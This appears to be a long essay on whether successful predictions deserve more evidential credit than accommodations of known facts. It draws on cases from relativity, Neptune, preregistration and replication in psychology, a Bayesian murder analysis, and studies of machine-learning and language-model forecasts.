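General relativity allows a more direct comparison, because the same theory accounted for an old fact and a new one. Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein derived it. Nobody had seen the sun bend starlight until British astronomers looked for the effect during the 1919 eclipse to test his theory. If physicists gave novel predictions extra credit, they should have been more impressed by the starlight result than by the explanation of Mercury's orbit.

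Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, searched the technical literature for signs of this and found very few. In the first two or three years after the eclipse, most physicists who compared the starlight result with the Mercury result thought they counted equally. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard the Mercury result as the stronger evidence. Brush mentions only two scientists, the physicist Richard Tolman and the astronomer Donald Menzel, who later gave the starlight result extra weight because it had been predicted.

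There were good reasons to prefer Mercury's orbit to the bending of starlight as evidence for Einstein's theory. The measurements were more accurate, since it is hard to take precise photographs during an eclipse, and the calculation relied on a deeper part of the theory. It also helped that the problem of Mercury's orbit was old. Astronomers had spent more than fifty years trying to explain the orbit with Newton's theory and had managed it only with implausible assumptions, so it seemed unlikely that anyone would soon find a good alternative to Einstein's explanation. Hardly anyone had yet tried to explain the bending of starlight, and the astronomer Robert Trumpler could not plausibly write that no other theory gave the right amount until about ten years after the eclipse.

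In Bayesian terms, how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on how probable the fact would be if the theory were false. That probability includes the chance that the fact follows from a rival theory nobody has thought of. Brush (2010) notes in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that when a prediction succeeds, we can't be sure that no other hypothesis would have led to it. A long history of failed attempts to explain a fact makes such a rival less likely. A new fact has no such history, but it acquires one if other attempts to explain it keep failing.

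Brush admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because the two results differed in more than their timing. Physicists may have given the forecast a little extra weight for coming before the evidence, but not so much that it outweighed the better data on Mercury. Their judgement also doesn't count against use-novelty, since most of them had no reason to think that Einstein had used Mercury's orbit to build his theory, and many called the shift in that orbit a "prediction".

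The forecast did bring the theory much more attention. Brush thinks the eclipse forced scientists to seriously consider a theory they might otherwise have ignored. This could also explain why chemists mentioned the periodic law more often after the discovery of gallium, even if they thought the known elements were better evidence for it.

A forecast can also influence the people who test it. The astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had a photographic plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein's prediction. He averaged it with another plate that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong. Chemists made the opposite mistake with tellurium. Mendeleev insisted that its atomic weight must be lower than iodine's, and when chemists measured it again, they got values that agreed with him, although it is actually slightly higher. Brush points out that it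 is a double standard to distrust theorists who know the data while trusting observers who know the theory. Measurements made before the theory was proposed are at least free of the bias that comes from knowing it.

Brush reached similar conclusions about Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrically charged gas in space and about the revival of big bang cosmology. Worrall did too after studying the report of the judges who gave Fresnel his prize for the wave theory of light. He found no sign that the bright spot impressed them more than the patterns at a straight edge, which had been known for decades. When Brush published his work on the periodic law, he called it the first case he had found in which scientists gave predictions substantial extra weight.

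### What other people think

If experts seldom give forecasts much extra credit, the idea that they do may come from the public. Scerri and Worrall suggest that non-experts can appreciate a successful forecast more easily than a natural explanation of known facts, because recognising one takes some knowledge of the theory.

The experiment by Strittmatter and colleagues on predicting and accommodating doctors gives some idea of how strong this preference is. All 101 participants read about both doctors in random order, and the order made no significant difference. They rated the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100, and explained their answers. In explaining their reliability ratings, 33 favoured the doctor who had made the forecast, 11 favoured the other and 57 had no preference. Thirty-seven participants rated the predicted diagnosis at exactly 50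 per cent, and 48 gave the accommodated one that rating.

This is a weaker preference than one might expect. The doctor had correctly named which three of 20 tests would come back positive, which someone guessing at random would manage only once in 1,140 tries. A competent doctor would do much better than chance, which may be why the forecast didn't amaze people. Some participants also misread the story, criticising the accommodating doctor for relying only on the test results although he had heard about all the patient's symptoms. The researchers note that a longer series of successful predictions might have impressed people more. They tested only one story, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to scientific theories.

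### The no-miracles argument

Scientists' habits don't settle whether forecasts deserve extra credit. For that we need to know what became of the theories that made successful ones.

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that scientific realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Musgrave later defended a version of this no-miracles argument that relies only on facts a theory was not built to fit. He argued that it would be an incredible coincidence for a theory to keep getting such facts right without being at least approximately true. Whewell had said much the same about Newton's theory and the discovery of Neptune.

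In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with the pessimistic induction. He argued that the history of science is full of theories that were successful in their day and that scientists later rejected as false, so we should expect the same to happen to ours. Realists answered that many of those theories had only accommodated what people already knew, and that critics can refute the no-miracles argument only with false theories that made successful novel predictions.

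Jarrett Leplin proposed two conditions for deciding which successes should count. A theorist could have arrived at the theory without the fact, and no rival theory at the time gave a good reason to expect the fact. He added the second condition because, if two incompatible theories both predict a fact, at least one is false and succeeded by luck, and luck might then explain the other's success too. Critics objected that a rival could appear a year later and raise the same doubt. It took a decade before Trumpler could dismiss other explanations of the bending of starlight, which suggests that this is a real problem.

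Critics of realism have cited Ptolemy's astronomy as a false theory that made successful predictions. Once Mars's small circle is fitted to the planet's positions in the sky, his model implies that Mars is closest to the earth, and so should look brightest, when it is moving backwards. This is correct, and it required no further adjustment. The small circle reproduces the effect of the earth's movement around the sun, so the model gets the changing distance between the two planets roughly right. But Ptolemy also fitted circles to the moon's positions, and that model implies, contrary to what anyone can see, that the moon sometimes looks almost twice as wide as at other times.

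Johannes Kepler also drew a true prediction from a false theory. In 1596 he proposed that a power from the sun pushed the planets along, though planets don't need pushing. He later inferred that the sun must be spinning, and soon after he published this in 1609, astronomers saw sunspots move across its face as it turned. This is only weak evidence against the view that successful predictions support a theory. The sun could only spin or not spin, so a false theory had a fair chance of being right about it.

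### Neptune and Vulcan

The prediction of Neptune was much less likely to be right by luck. In September 1846 Le Verrier sent the Berlin Observatory the position he had calculated for an unseen planet that was pulling Uranus off course. Johann Galle found Neptune the night the letter arrived, less than one degree from that position.

Yet Le Verrier was wrong about much of Neptune's orbit. He and the English mathematician John Couch Adams, who made a similar calculation, both started from Bode's law, the numerical pattern in the planets' distances that Keynes distrusted. Le Verrier predicted a planet about twice as heavy as Neptune and about 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, whereas Neptune is 30 times as far. These errors largely cancelled out, since a heavier planet further away in the same direction pulls on Uranus in much the same way. The philosopher Timothy Lyons therefore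 counts the discovery as a success that depended partly on false assumptions.

In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same solution for Mercury, suggesting that a planet or a group of smaller bodies circled the sun inside its orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then wrote to say that he had seen a dark spot cross the sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and calculated an orbit for the new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Other astronomers reported sightings over the next twenty years, but nobody could confirm them. Le Verrier told astronomers to watch for Vulcan crossing the sun in March 1877, and they saw nothing. He died later that year, still convinced that it existed.

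Le Verrier used the same theory and method to predict both Neptune and Vulcan, and he was right that something was wrong with Mercury's predicted orbit. By Maher's reasoning, the discovery of Neptune should have raised astronomers' trust in the method, and so their confidence that Vulcan existed. It did, and this misled them, because Vulcan does not exist.

This doesn't refute Maher, because a reliable method can still fail. Suppose an astronomer in 1845 thought the method's success rate was equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent. After the success with Neptune, she should give it a two in three chance of working the next time. That would have been a reasonable estimate for Vulcan in 1859, and it leaves a one in three chance of failure, a good deal more than many astronomers allowed for after Neptune.

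The method had other successes. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel inferred from the wobbling path of the star Sirius that it had an unseen companion, and Alvan Graham Clark saw the companion in 1862. The method's apparent success with Pluto was a coincidence. Percival Lowell thought that Uranus was still slightly off course after allowing for Neptune, and calculated where a further planet might be. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of Lowell's positions. But Pluto is far too light to have had the effect Lowell described, and the remaining discrepancies in Uranus's path disappeared when astronomers used a more accurate figure for Neptune's mass. Such coincidences, which proponents of the no-miracles argument consider incredible, do sometimes happen, especially when people search a large part of the sky.

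### Which parts of a theory earn the credit

Many realists now accept that a successful theory may be false as a whole. They argue that a novel success supports only the parts of the theory that produced it, and that later theories usually keep those parts. Philosophers call this selective realism. Its defenders point to nineteenth-century optics, where later theories kept the wave mathematics that had led to the successful predictions but dropped the ether.

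Selective realism accounts fairly well for the discovery of Neptune. Galle only needed to know where to look, and Le Verrier got the direction right because gravity works very nearly as Newton said and a large planet was pulling on Uranus. His error about the distance made little difference. Astronomers still accept that the planet exists and still use Newton's law for most purposes, but they have given up Bode's law as a guide to where planets must be.

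Sorting the parts of a theory is much harder before its successor arrives. An astronomer in 1859 who asked which part of Newton's theory had led to Neptune's discovery would have named the law of gravitation first, the part that failed for Mercury. The law fails only very slightly, and mainly close to the sun, where gravity is strongest. Neptune's discovery was excellent evidence that the law is accurate enough to locate a distant planet but much weaker evidence that it is exact everywhere, though nobody in 1859 knew where it would start to fail.

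One partial remedy is to change an assumption and see whether the forecast changes with it. Adams did this when he repeated his calculation with Neptune a little closer to the sun. The result fitted the observations of Uranus slightly better, and he suspected that the true distance was smaller still. If an assumption can be varied without affecting the forecast, it gets little credit when the forecast succeeds. The test works well for a number such as a distance, but not for an assumption that scientists can't imagine doing without.

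Nineteenth-century physicists could not see how there could be waves without something to carry them, so they took the success of the wave theory of light as evidence that the ether existed. Mendeleev trusted their conclusion enough to look for a place for the ether in his periodic table. He thought it was made of a proposed element, newtonium, with an atomic weight of 0.17. The philosopher Gauvain Leconte concludes that a successful prediction entitles us to believe only that some part of the theory is true, without knowing which part.

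## Whether prediction protects against bad research practice

Mendeleev published his predictions of new elements years before chemists found them, so anyone could check that he had not fitted his table to the discoveries. Readers of a modern research paper often have only the authors' word that the hypothesis came before the results. Over the past fifteen years or so, many psychologists and economists have come to doubt that this is enough, and they ask researchers to record their predictions in advance, which turns predictivism into a rule for conducting research.

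### Accommodation in disguise

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. It means devising a hypothesis from results and then writing as if one had held it all along. Suppose a psychologist tests whether music improves memory and finds no effect except among left-handed women. She is HARKing if her paper opens with reasons to expect an effect in left-handed women. She did nothing wrong by noticing the pattern, but her readers can't tell how many other groups she looked at first.

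In selective analysis, often called p-hacking, a researcher analyses the data in several ways and reports the analysis that gives the result she wants. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who measures memory in several ways and reports only the best result is more likely to get a significant result by chance, as in Mayo's example of comparing children on 20 characteristics.

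Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* describes both practices as accommodations disguised as predictions. This description fits HARKing exactly but selective analysis less well, because a researcher who analyzes selectively may really have stated her hypothesis before seeing any data. Even a sincere prediction does not protect her readers, though, if she then adjusts the analysis instead of the hypothesis to fit the data.

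A researcher may search for a favourable analysis without realising it. Choi borrows an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, in which a researcher predicts that Democrats will do better on a mathematics problem about healthcare and Republicans on one about the military. He can say that men are more ideological if the pattern appears only among men, or that women are more sensitive to context if it appears only among women. He might not notice that he is searching because he runs only one analysis, although different data would have led him to a different one.

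### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers deposit their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public archive before they collect or examine the data. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs such an archive, promoted the practice with colleagues in 2018. Choi thinks some of their statements come close to the null support thesis, because they suggest that only predicted results are evidence for a finding.

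Preregistration doesn't need such a strong justification. Choi argues that weak predictivists also have reasons to want it. Maher's argument requires an estimate of how often a method succeeds, and a preregistration archive can include the failures that journals leave out. Lange worried about theories whose parts don't support each other. Suppose a paper reports 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, but the researchers had planned 35. A reader who compares the paper with the plan will suspect that they dropped the 15 tosses that spoiled the pattern. Mayo's account requires knowing how many comparisons the researchers could have reported, as readers of Kish's study of infants needed to know.

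Registered Reports are a stricter form of preregistration. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan. The early commitment to publish removes much of the reward for getting a positive result, whereas ordinary preregistration only makes it easier to catch people who changed their plans.

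### Positive results before and after

If researchers had been producing positive results by HARKing and selective analysis, a rule that stopped them should make positive results rarer. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard, only two did. Other things changed over those decades too, and it may have become harder for new drugs to improve on existing care as that care got better, but a fall from 57 to 8 per cent is very large.

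In a similar comparison for psychology in 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, against 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because the researchers doubted the original findings, but even among those on new questions only 50 per cent supported their first hypothesis.

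A simple calculation suggests that 96 per cent is the less believable figure. If half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and studies detect 80 per cent of real effects and report an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none, about 43 per cent of studies will be positive. To reach 96 per cent honestly, nearly all the hypotheses would have to be true and nearly all the studies of them would have to detect the effect. As Choi notes, other research on the field contradicts both assumptions.

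Ordinary preregistration has a much weaker record. In a study Choi cites, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies tended to have larger samples but did not report fewer positive results.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Selective analysis, or p-hacking, tends to leave an excess of results just past the threshold for significance. Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between preregistered trials and others, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it.

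This makes sense, because a researcher who registers only that she will study music and memory can still choose among many analyses later. Even a detailed plan restrains her only if somebody checks that she followed it. Choi cites several studies that found frequent departures from registered plans, especially in sampling and statistical analysis, and another that estimated that nearly half of the studies registered in the Center for Open Science's archive go unpublished. This evidence doesn't prove that detailed plans cause better behaviour, because careful researchers may be more likely to write them, and doubtful hypotheses may be more likely to end up in Registered Reports.

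### A retracted success

Fewer positive results are an improvement only if the remaining ones are more trustworthy, so it matters whether preregistered findings hold up when other people repeat the work. The usual replication rate is not high. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 55 per cent of the claims and 49 per cent of the papers.

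In 2023 Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, including Nosek, reported a far higher replication rate of 86 per cent. Four laboratories had spent six years making 16 new discoveries and replicating each other's, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. According to the Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working*, the effects in the replications were on average 97 per cent as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier projects.

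Nature Human Behaviour retracted the paper in September 2024. Bak-Coleman and Devezer had pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024) that the project was designed to test whether the mere act of studying an effect could make it shrink, as one of the researchers suspected. The data did not support this idea, and the published paper reported those results mostly in its supplement. It presented the replication rate as the main finding and wrongly stated that the analyses behind it were preregistered. The journal's reasons for the retraction included "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The researchers accepted that they had misdescribed the preregistration but disputed other criticisms.

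Choosing a measure of replication success after seeing the data can greatly change the result. The 2026 project tried 13 measures, and its estimates of the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. Jessica Hullman reviewed the retracted paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she reports that the paper sometimes counted effects from pilot studies as the original discoveries and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory tests. She could find preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots.

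The 16 effects may well be real, since repeating an experiment in four laboratories is good evidence whatever the authors first meant to study. But the project had no comparison group of laboratories that worked as usual, so even an honest report could not have shown that preregistration was responsible for the success. Large samples alone might explain much of it, or the effects may have been easy to replicate.

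### Dellsén's argument for accommodation

All these safeguards are meant to stop researchers from fitting their hypotheses or analyses to the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, worries about the reverse, fitting the data to the hypothesis. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make sure it appears. She can invent measurements, leave out those that conflict with her prediction, or see what she hopes to see. If she had gathered the data before forming a theory, she could not have slanted them towards it, and she could have achieved a perfect fit honestly by choosing a theory to match.

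One of Dellsén's examples is the French physicist René Blondlot, who announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new radiation, N-rays, which made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, although N-rays don't exist. Blondlot and at least some of the others seem to have been sincere. Dellsén also cites a review of surveys in which about 2 per cent of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had.

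To show how doubts about data affect a theory, Dellsén uses a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is less than certain. If H is the hypothesis and D the statement that the reported data are accurate, then:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not-D) × new P(not-D)

Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. An observer who is 98 per cent sure that accommodated data are accurate should give the theory a probability of 0.79. If she is only 90 per cent sure that predicted data are accurate, she should give it 0.75. In any such comparison, the theory gets a higher probability from accommodation, provided that the data would support it equally well in both cases if they were accurate.

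Predictivists deny that proviso, so an observer has to weigh the two effects against each other. In the earlier example based on White's archer, a theory had a probability of 0.45 before the evidence, 0.89 if it predicted a fact and 0.75 if its author selected the theory to fit the fact. Suppose the observer trusts the accommodated fact completely but thinks the predicted one may have been invented, which would leave the theory at 0.45. She should prefer the accommodating theory only if she thinks the chance of invention is more than about 32 per cent. The rate of fraud that scientists admit to is far below that. Self-deception like Blondlot's might be common enough in a field where results depend on judging a faint difference by eye.

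Choi objects that scientists who build a theory to fit existing data also have motives to favor some data over others, since they may want a theory that is simple, surprising or suited to their past work. Even old records can become biased if a scientist corrects some readings and discards others after she has a theory. Dellsén suggests that nobody can reasonably dismiss the fit between climate models and earlier measurements as the result of fraud, but this is true only if others can inspect later corrections to the measurements.

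Another problem with his argument is that he defines prediction by whether the theorist designed the theory to fit the data, while the danger he describes depends on whether people had the theory when they gathered the data. In the case of Mercury's orbit, Einstein did not adjust his equations to fit the data, and the nineteenth-century astronomers who gathered it could not have been trying to support his theory. A known fact that was not needed to build the theory can therefore have the advantages of both prediction and accommodation.

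When outsiders collect the data, most of Dellsén's advantage disappears. Lecoq de Boisbaudran had not heard of Mendeleev's forecast when he discovered gallium, so he had no reason to produce a match. An outsider who knows the theory is less reliable, as the chemists who remeasured tellurium showed. Blind analysis can help. In one method, a colleague adds a secret number to every measurement and reveals it only after the analysts have decided how to treat the data. Until then, the analysts don't know the actual result, so they can't steer it towards a prediction. The colleague still could, and blinding doesn't stop anyone from inventing measurements.

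Choi replies to Dellsén that preregistered predictions are about as trustworthy as accommodated data, because a registered plan limits selective reporting and journals that require one often require the raw data as well. The first point is fair if researchers keep to the plan, but a dishonest researcher can register a plan and then invent data that follow it. A reviewer of Choi's paper observed that open data, rather than the plan, help to expose fabrication. Choi accepts this and replies that the two practices often go together, but that is of little use to someone reading a study that has only one of them.

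### Syrjänen's comparison

Syrjänen wants evaluators to judge a theory by how well it predicts and to ignore novelty. Mortera and Thompson report that in 2023 he argued more broadly that prediction and accommodation now seem roughly equal, or that accommodation is even superior. In his dissertation, Syrjänen accepts that people who accommodate data may overfit, hunt through variables for correlations, or fudge a theory in the way Lipton described. But he thinks the preference for prediction mostly disappears once we count prediction's own problems. Where some advantage remains, he adds, a larger amount of accommodated evidence can often outweigh it.

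The evidence on selective analysis supports him to some extent. A researcher who sincerely predicts that music improves memory can try five measures as easily as a researcher with no hypothesis, and may be more determined to do so. If 20 laboratories test the same false prediction and only the successful ones publish, readers will see one or two impressive predictions and none of the failures.

Still, nobody has measured how often each kind of fault occurs well enough to say that they are "roughly on a par". The balance also depends on how a study was done. If outsiders collect the data and analyse them blind, following a detailed plan that the theorist can't alter, most of the dangers of prediction are removed. She could still look at the finished results and add a special exception to her theory, so here prediction has a clear advantage. Accommodation is safer if the theory is a short formula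 whose every adjustment is visible, and its author measures the predicted result alone in her own laboratory. Her colleagues can check the formula for fudges but not the measurement, so they would do better to rely on somebody else's data, even if she fitted the formula to them.

### The murder case

Mortera and Thompson analyse a murder case that shows where the order of events enters the calculation. Police saw the defendant running from a park where someone had stabbed a drug dealer to death. The defendant says the killer was Samoan, and DNA from the scene suggests this too. Mortera and Thompson use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each piece of evidence to whatever affects its probability. They start by giving equal probabilities to the defendant being the killer and being a witness.

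| Evidence | Probability if he is the killer | Probability if he is a witness | Probability of guilt so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 55% |
| He had the victim's blood on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Nobody else was seen nearby | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| He refused to answer police questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 97% |

These figures are the authors' own judgements, and none depends on when the defendant thought of his story. The odds of guilt at this point are about 37.6 to 1.

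The rest of their calculation, simplified, compares the possibility that the defendant did it with the possibility that a Samoan did. Pacific Islanders make up about one per cent of the city, so the odds against a Samoan killer are a hundred times longer, or 3,760 to 1. The DNA evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 300, which reduces these odds to about 12.5 to 1.

The last step is to account for the defendant's statement that he saw a Samoan kill the dealer. If this is true, he would certainly say so, whether or not he knew about the DNA report. If he is guilty and had not heard about the report, he is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of inventing a Samoan killer. The statement is then 20 times as probable if it is true, and the odds of guilt fall to about 0.6 to 1, a probability of 38 per cent. If he is guilty and knew about the report, he would certainly tell this story. The statement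 is then equally probable either way, so the odds stay at 12.5 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. The full network, which allows for other killers and other complications, gives 36 per cent and over 90 per cent respectively.

So the DNA and everything the police found count for the same amount in both versions. Only the probability that a guilty man would tell this story changes, from 0.05 to 1. The probability of guilt depends heavily on the 0.05 figure. If a guilty man who hadn't heard about the report had only a 1 per cent chance of naming a Samoan, which the authors considered, the simplified calculation would put the probability of guilt at 11 per cent. If he had a 20 per cent chance, it would be 71 per cent.

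Mortera and Thompson add that the case doesn't support a general preference for new evidence. The DNA report is the newer evidence when the defendant speaks first, but if the report comes first, his statement is the newer evidence and is nearly worthless.

The same model can represent Dellsén's worry. Suppose the defendant speaks first, but the consultant who interprets the DNA is willing to write whatever report would support his story. The report would then be as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent. It would no longer lower the odds of guilt by a factor of 300, so they would go back up to 188 to 1, even though the defendant made a risky prediction that apparently came true. The jury therefore needs to know that the defendant hadn't seen the report and that nobody wrote it to suit him.

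### Safeguards on each side

A dated record, such as a preregistration or a police note of what a defendant said, can show that a claim came before the evidence. Such a record addresses only one of the ways a good fit between claim and evidence can mislead.

| Danger | Does a dated prediction prevent it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the theory to fit the results | Yes | Keeping some existing data from the theorist |
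| Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Only if the record includes a detailed plan and someone checks it | Blind analysis |
| Leaving failures unpublished | No | A journal's promise to publish before the results are in |
| Slanting the measurements | No | Outside or blinded observers |
| Inventing the data | No | Open raw data and independent replication |

Most of these safeguards work just as well for known facts. A theorist can set aside half of an old set of measurements that other people made for another purpose, and let a colleague test her theory on that half. This protects against bad practice better than announcing a forecast, measuring the outcome herself and deciding afterwards which measurements to count.

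## When an AI system's correct answer is a prediction

Machine-learning researchers routinely test a model on examples left out of its training and call its answers predictions. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) accept this as technical usage but argue that most of the correct answers are closer to what philosophers call accommodations.

### Shared patterns

Pizzochero and Ratti start from White's idea that a theorist selects a theory. Training a neural network similarly selects one setting of its parameters from all those its design allows. A correct answer about a picture is an accommodation if training selected the setting to give that answer for that picture. They hold that training selects a network to fit patterns, not individual pictures, so a correct answer about a new picture can also be an accommodation rather than a prediction. On their criterion,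 a correct answer is an accommodation to the extent that the new input shares its patterns with the training data.

Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate this with a network that looks for breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The images came from two Dutch hospitals that prepare and stain their slides differently. They trained the network on up to 32,000 small patches from one hospital, and tested it on slides held back from that hospital and on all 34,904 patches from the other. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a random cancerous patch as more likely to be cancerous than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Over five runs, the network averaged 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

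New patches from the first hospital match the training data in both the look of tumours and the local staining. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore count correct answers about them as pure accommodations, at least in the ideal case where nothing else differs. Patches from the second hospital match only in the look of tumours, so correct answers about them fall between pure accommodation and pure prediction. A pure prediction would need an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer would then be luck.

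Nobody can inspect these patterns directly, so Pizzochero and Ratti estimate how familiar an input is. The network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and patches that it treats alike get similar lists. With every list scaled to length one, the prediction score is:

S = average distance from the input to its k nearest training examples ÷ √2

With k set at 1, a score of 0 means the input is identical to a training example, and 1 means it is as different as possible from all of them. With k at 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network's correct answers were therefore mostly on familiar inputs, and it was more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar ones. Pizzochero and Ratti also tested ESM-2, a much larger protein model, by hiding parts of 300 proteins that entered a database about five years after the model's training data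 ended. The median score for its correct answers was 0.17.

These low scores are hard to interpret. Correct answers about new patches from the first hospital had a median score of 0.10 with k at 1 and 0.18 with k at 1,000, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 for the second hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the second hospital's patches were mostly familiar. But it could also mean that the score barely registers staining, which is the difference they were studying. A network that had correctly learned to ignore staining would give patches from both hospitals similar lists, so its scores would be low too.

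### Whether the criterion goes too far

Pizzochero and Ratti consider the objection that their criterion would turn all of science into accommodation. The bending of starlight, for instance, depends on regularities of gravity that were already in data available to Einstein. They reply that Einstein also relied on principles that didn't come from those data, such as the equivalence principle, according to which the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. His prediction about starlight rests partly on these principles. A network has only general-purpose constraints, so its output for a new input rests almost entirely on its training data.

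The reply works for Einstein but not for more modest science. The student who worked out a rule for her spring from light weights had no deep principles to rely on, and the heavy weight stretches the spring according to the same pattern. By this criterion, her correct figure for the heavy weight is an accommodation, although she never opened her teacher's notebook. The wavelengths that Balmer's formula gave before he knew about them are accommodations too. Under this criterion, a theory found in data can hardly predict anything except by luck.

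It also assumes something that has to be tested. Suppose one network has learned to recognise tumours, and another has learned a quirk of the first hospital's slides that happens to go with tumours there. Both could reach 0.98 on new slides from that hospital, but only the network that recognises tumours would do well at the second hospital. Before the test, nobody could be sure which kind of network Pizzochero and Ratti had trained.

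If use-novelty makes a match a prediction, then correct answers about new patches from either hospital are predictions. Correct answers on the first hospital's patches help rule out overfitting, and correct answers on the second's also help rule out reliance on the first hospital's staining. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success under changed conditions is better evidence for a network. This is close to Whewell's view that a theory gains the most support from explaining facts of a different kind from those used to form it. Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion works better as a measure of how demanding a test was than as a definition of prediction.

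### Answers and written theories

The tumour network labels tissue without giving an explanation. A language model can also write a theory, which people can read, criticise and use to derive forecasts. Even if the model generated every word from patterns in its training text, the theory may entail a fact that played no part in its construction. Pizzochero and Ratti's conclusion about a model's answers therefore doesn't settle the status of the theories it writes.

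It is hard, though, to show that a language model didn't use a fact. Historians can look through a physicist's letters, but nobody can list which of the millions of documents in a model's training data shaped a given theory. Any fact that was public before the model's training ended may have shaped it. Temporal novelty is therefore the most practical way to ensure use-novelty.

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested written theories this way in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*. Their system produced 2,856 theories about AI research from 13,744 papers. Each theory contained one or more laws and the conditions under which they should hold. A language model then worked out what each law predicted and looked for evidence in 4,554 papers published after the cutoff date for the system's information.

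When the researchers asked the system for accurate laws, about 90 per cent of the relevant evidence supported the laws it proposed. When they asked for novel laws, the figure was 61 per cent if the system had papers to read and 34 per cent if it relied on its training. Popper would have discounted much of the first result, since a law that any expert would expect to hold runs little risk of being refuted. The novel laws ran more risk, but later papers had tested only 16 per cent of those proposed with papers to read and 4 per cent of those proposed from training alone.

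A model may also forecast well even when its theory contributes nothing to the forecast. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a planned change to a machine-learning system should work, and then forecast the effect. Across 336 cases, they could not confirm that the explanations improved the forecasts. In one group of 72 cases, the average error was 0.0206 with only a description of the experiment, 0.0204 with the explanation written for that case, and 0.0202 with an explanation borrowed from another case. The explanations did make repeated forecasts agree much more closely with each other, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

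In a separate check, an explanation written by the researchers cut the forecasting model's error by 2.6 percentage points, so the model could make use of a good explanation. Successful forecasts should therefore count in favour of an AI's theory only if they follow from the theory. One way to check this is to give the theory to somebody else and see whether they arrive at the same forecasts.

### Forecasting experiments

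Forecasts made without a theory can still show how far to trust the forecaster, as in Maher's coin example. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, language models in 2024 picked the correct result of neuroscience studies 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. Researchers have since tried harder questions and newer models.

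Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. They trained it on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, it was right on 29 (64.4 per cent), while panels drawn from 25 experts were right on 22 (48.9 per cent). With so few pairs, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. On a full set of 1,585 pairs, the model scored 77 per cent. At least one idea in each pair had been published after the model's original training data ended. It scored 63.6 per cent on a set of unpublished ideas. Without the training on earlier comparisons, it did about as well as guessing.

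*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, by then an old model, to forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, although it overestimated the size of the effects. It also did well on studies that were not public when its training data ended.

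The natural sciences proved harder. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using only papers published after March 2025 to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The models got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and human experts about 20 per cent. But the experts knew much better which questions they could answer. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time however predictable they judged the outcome to be. The experts' forecasts would therefore be far more useful to someone deciding which experiments to skip.

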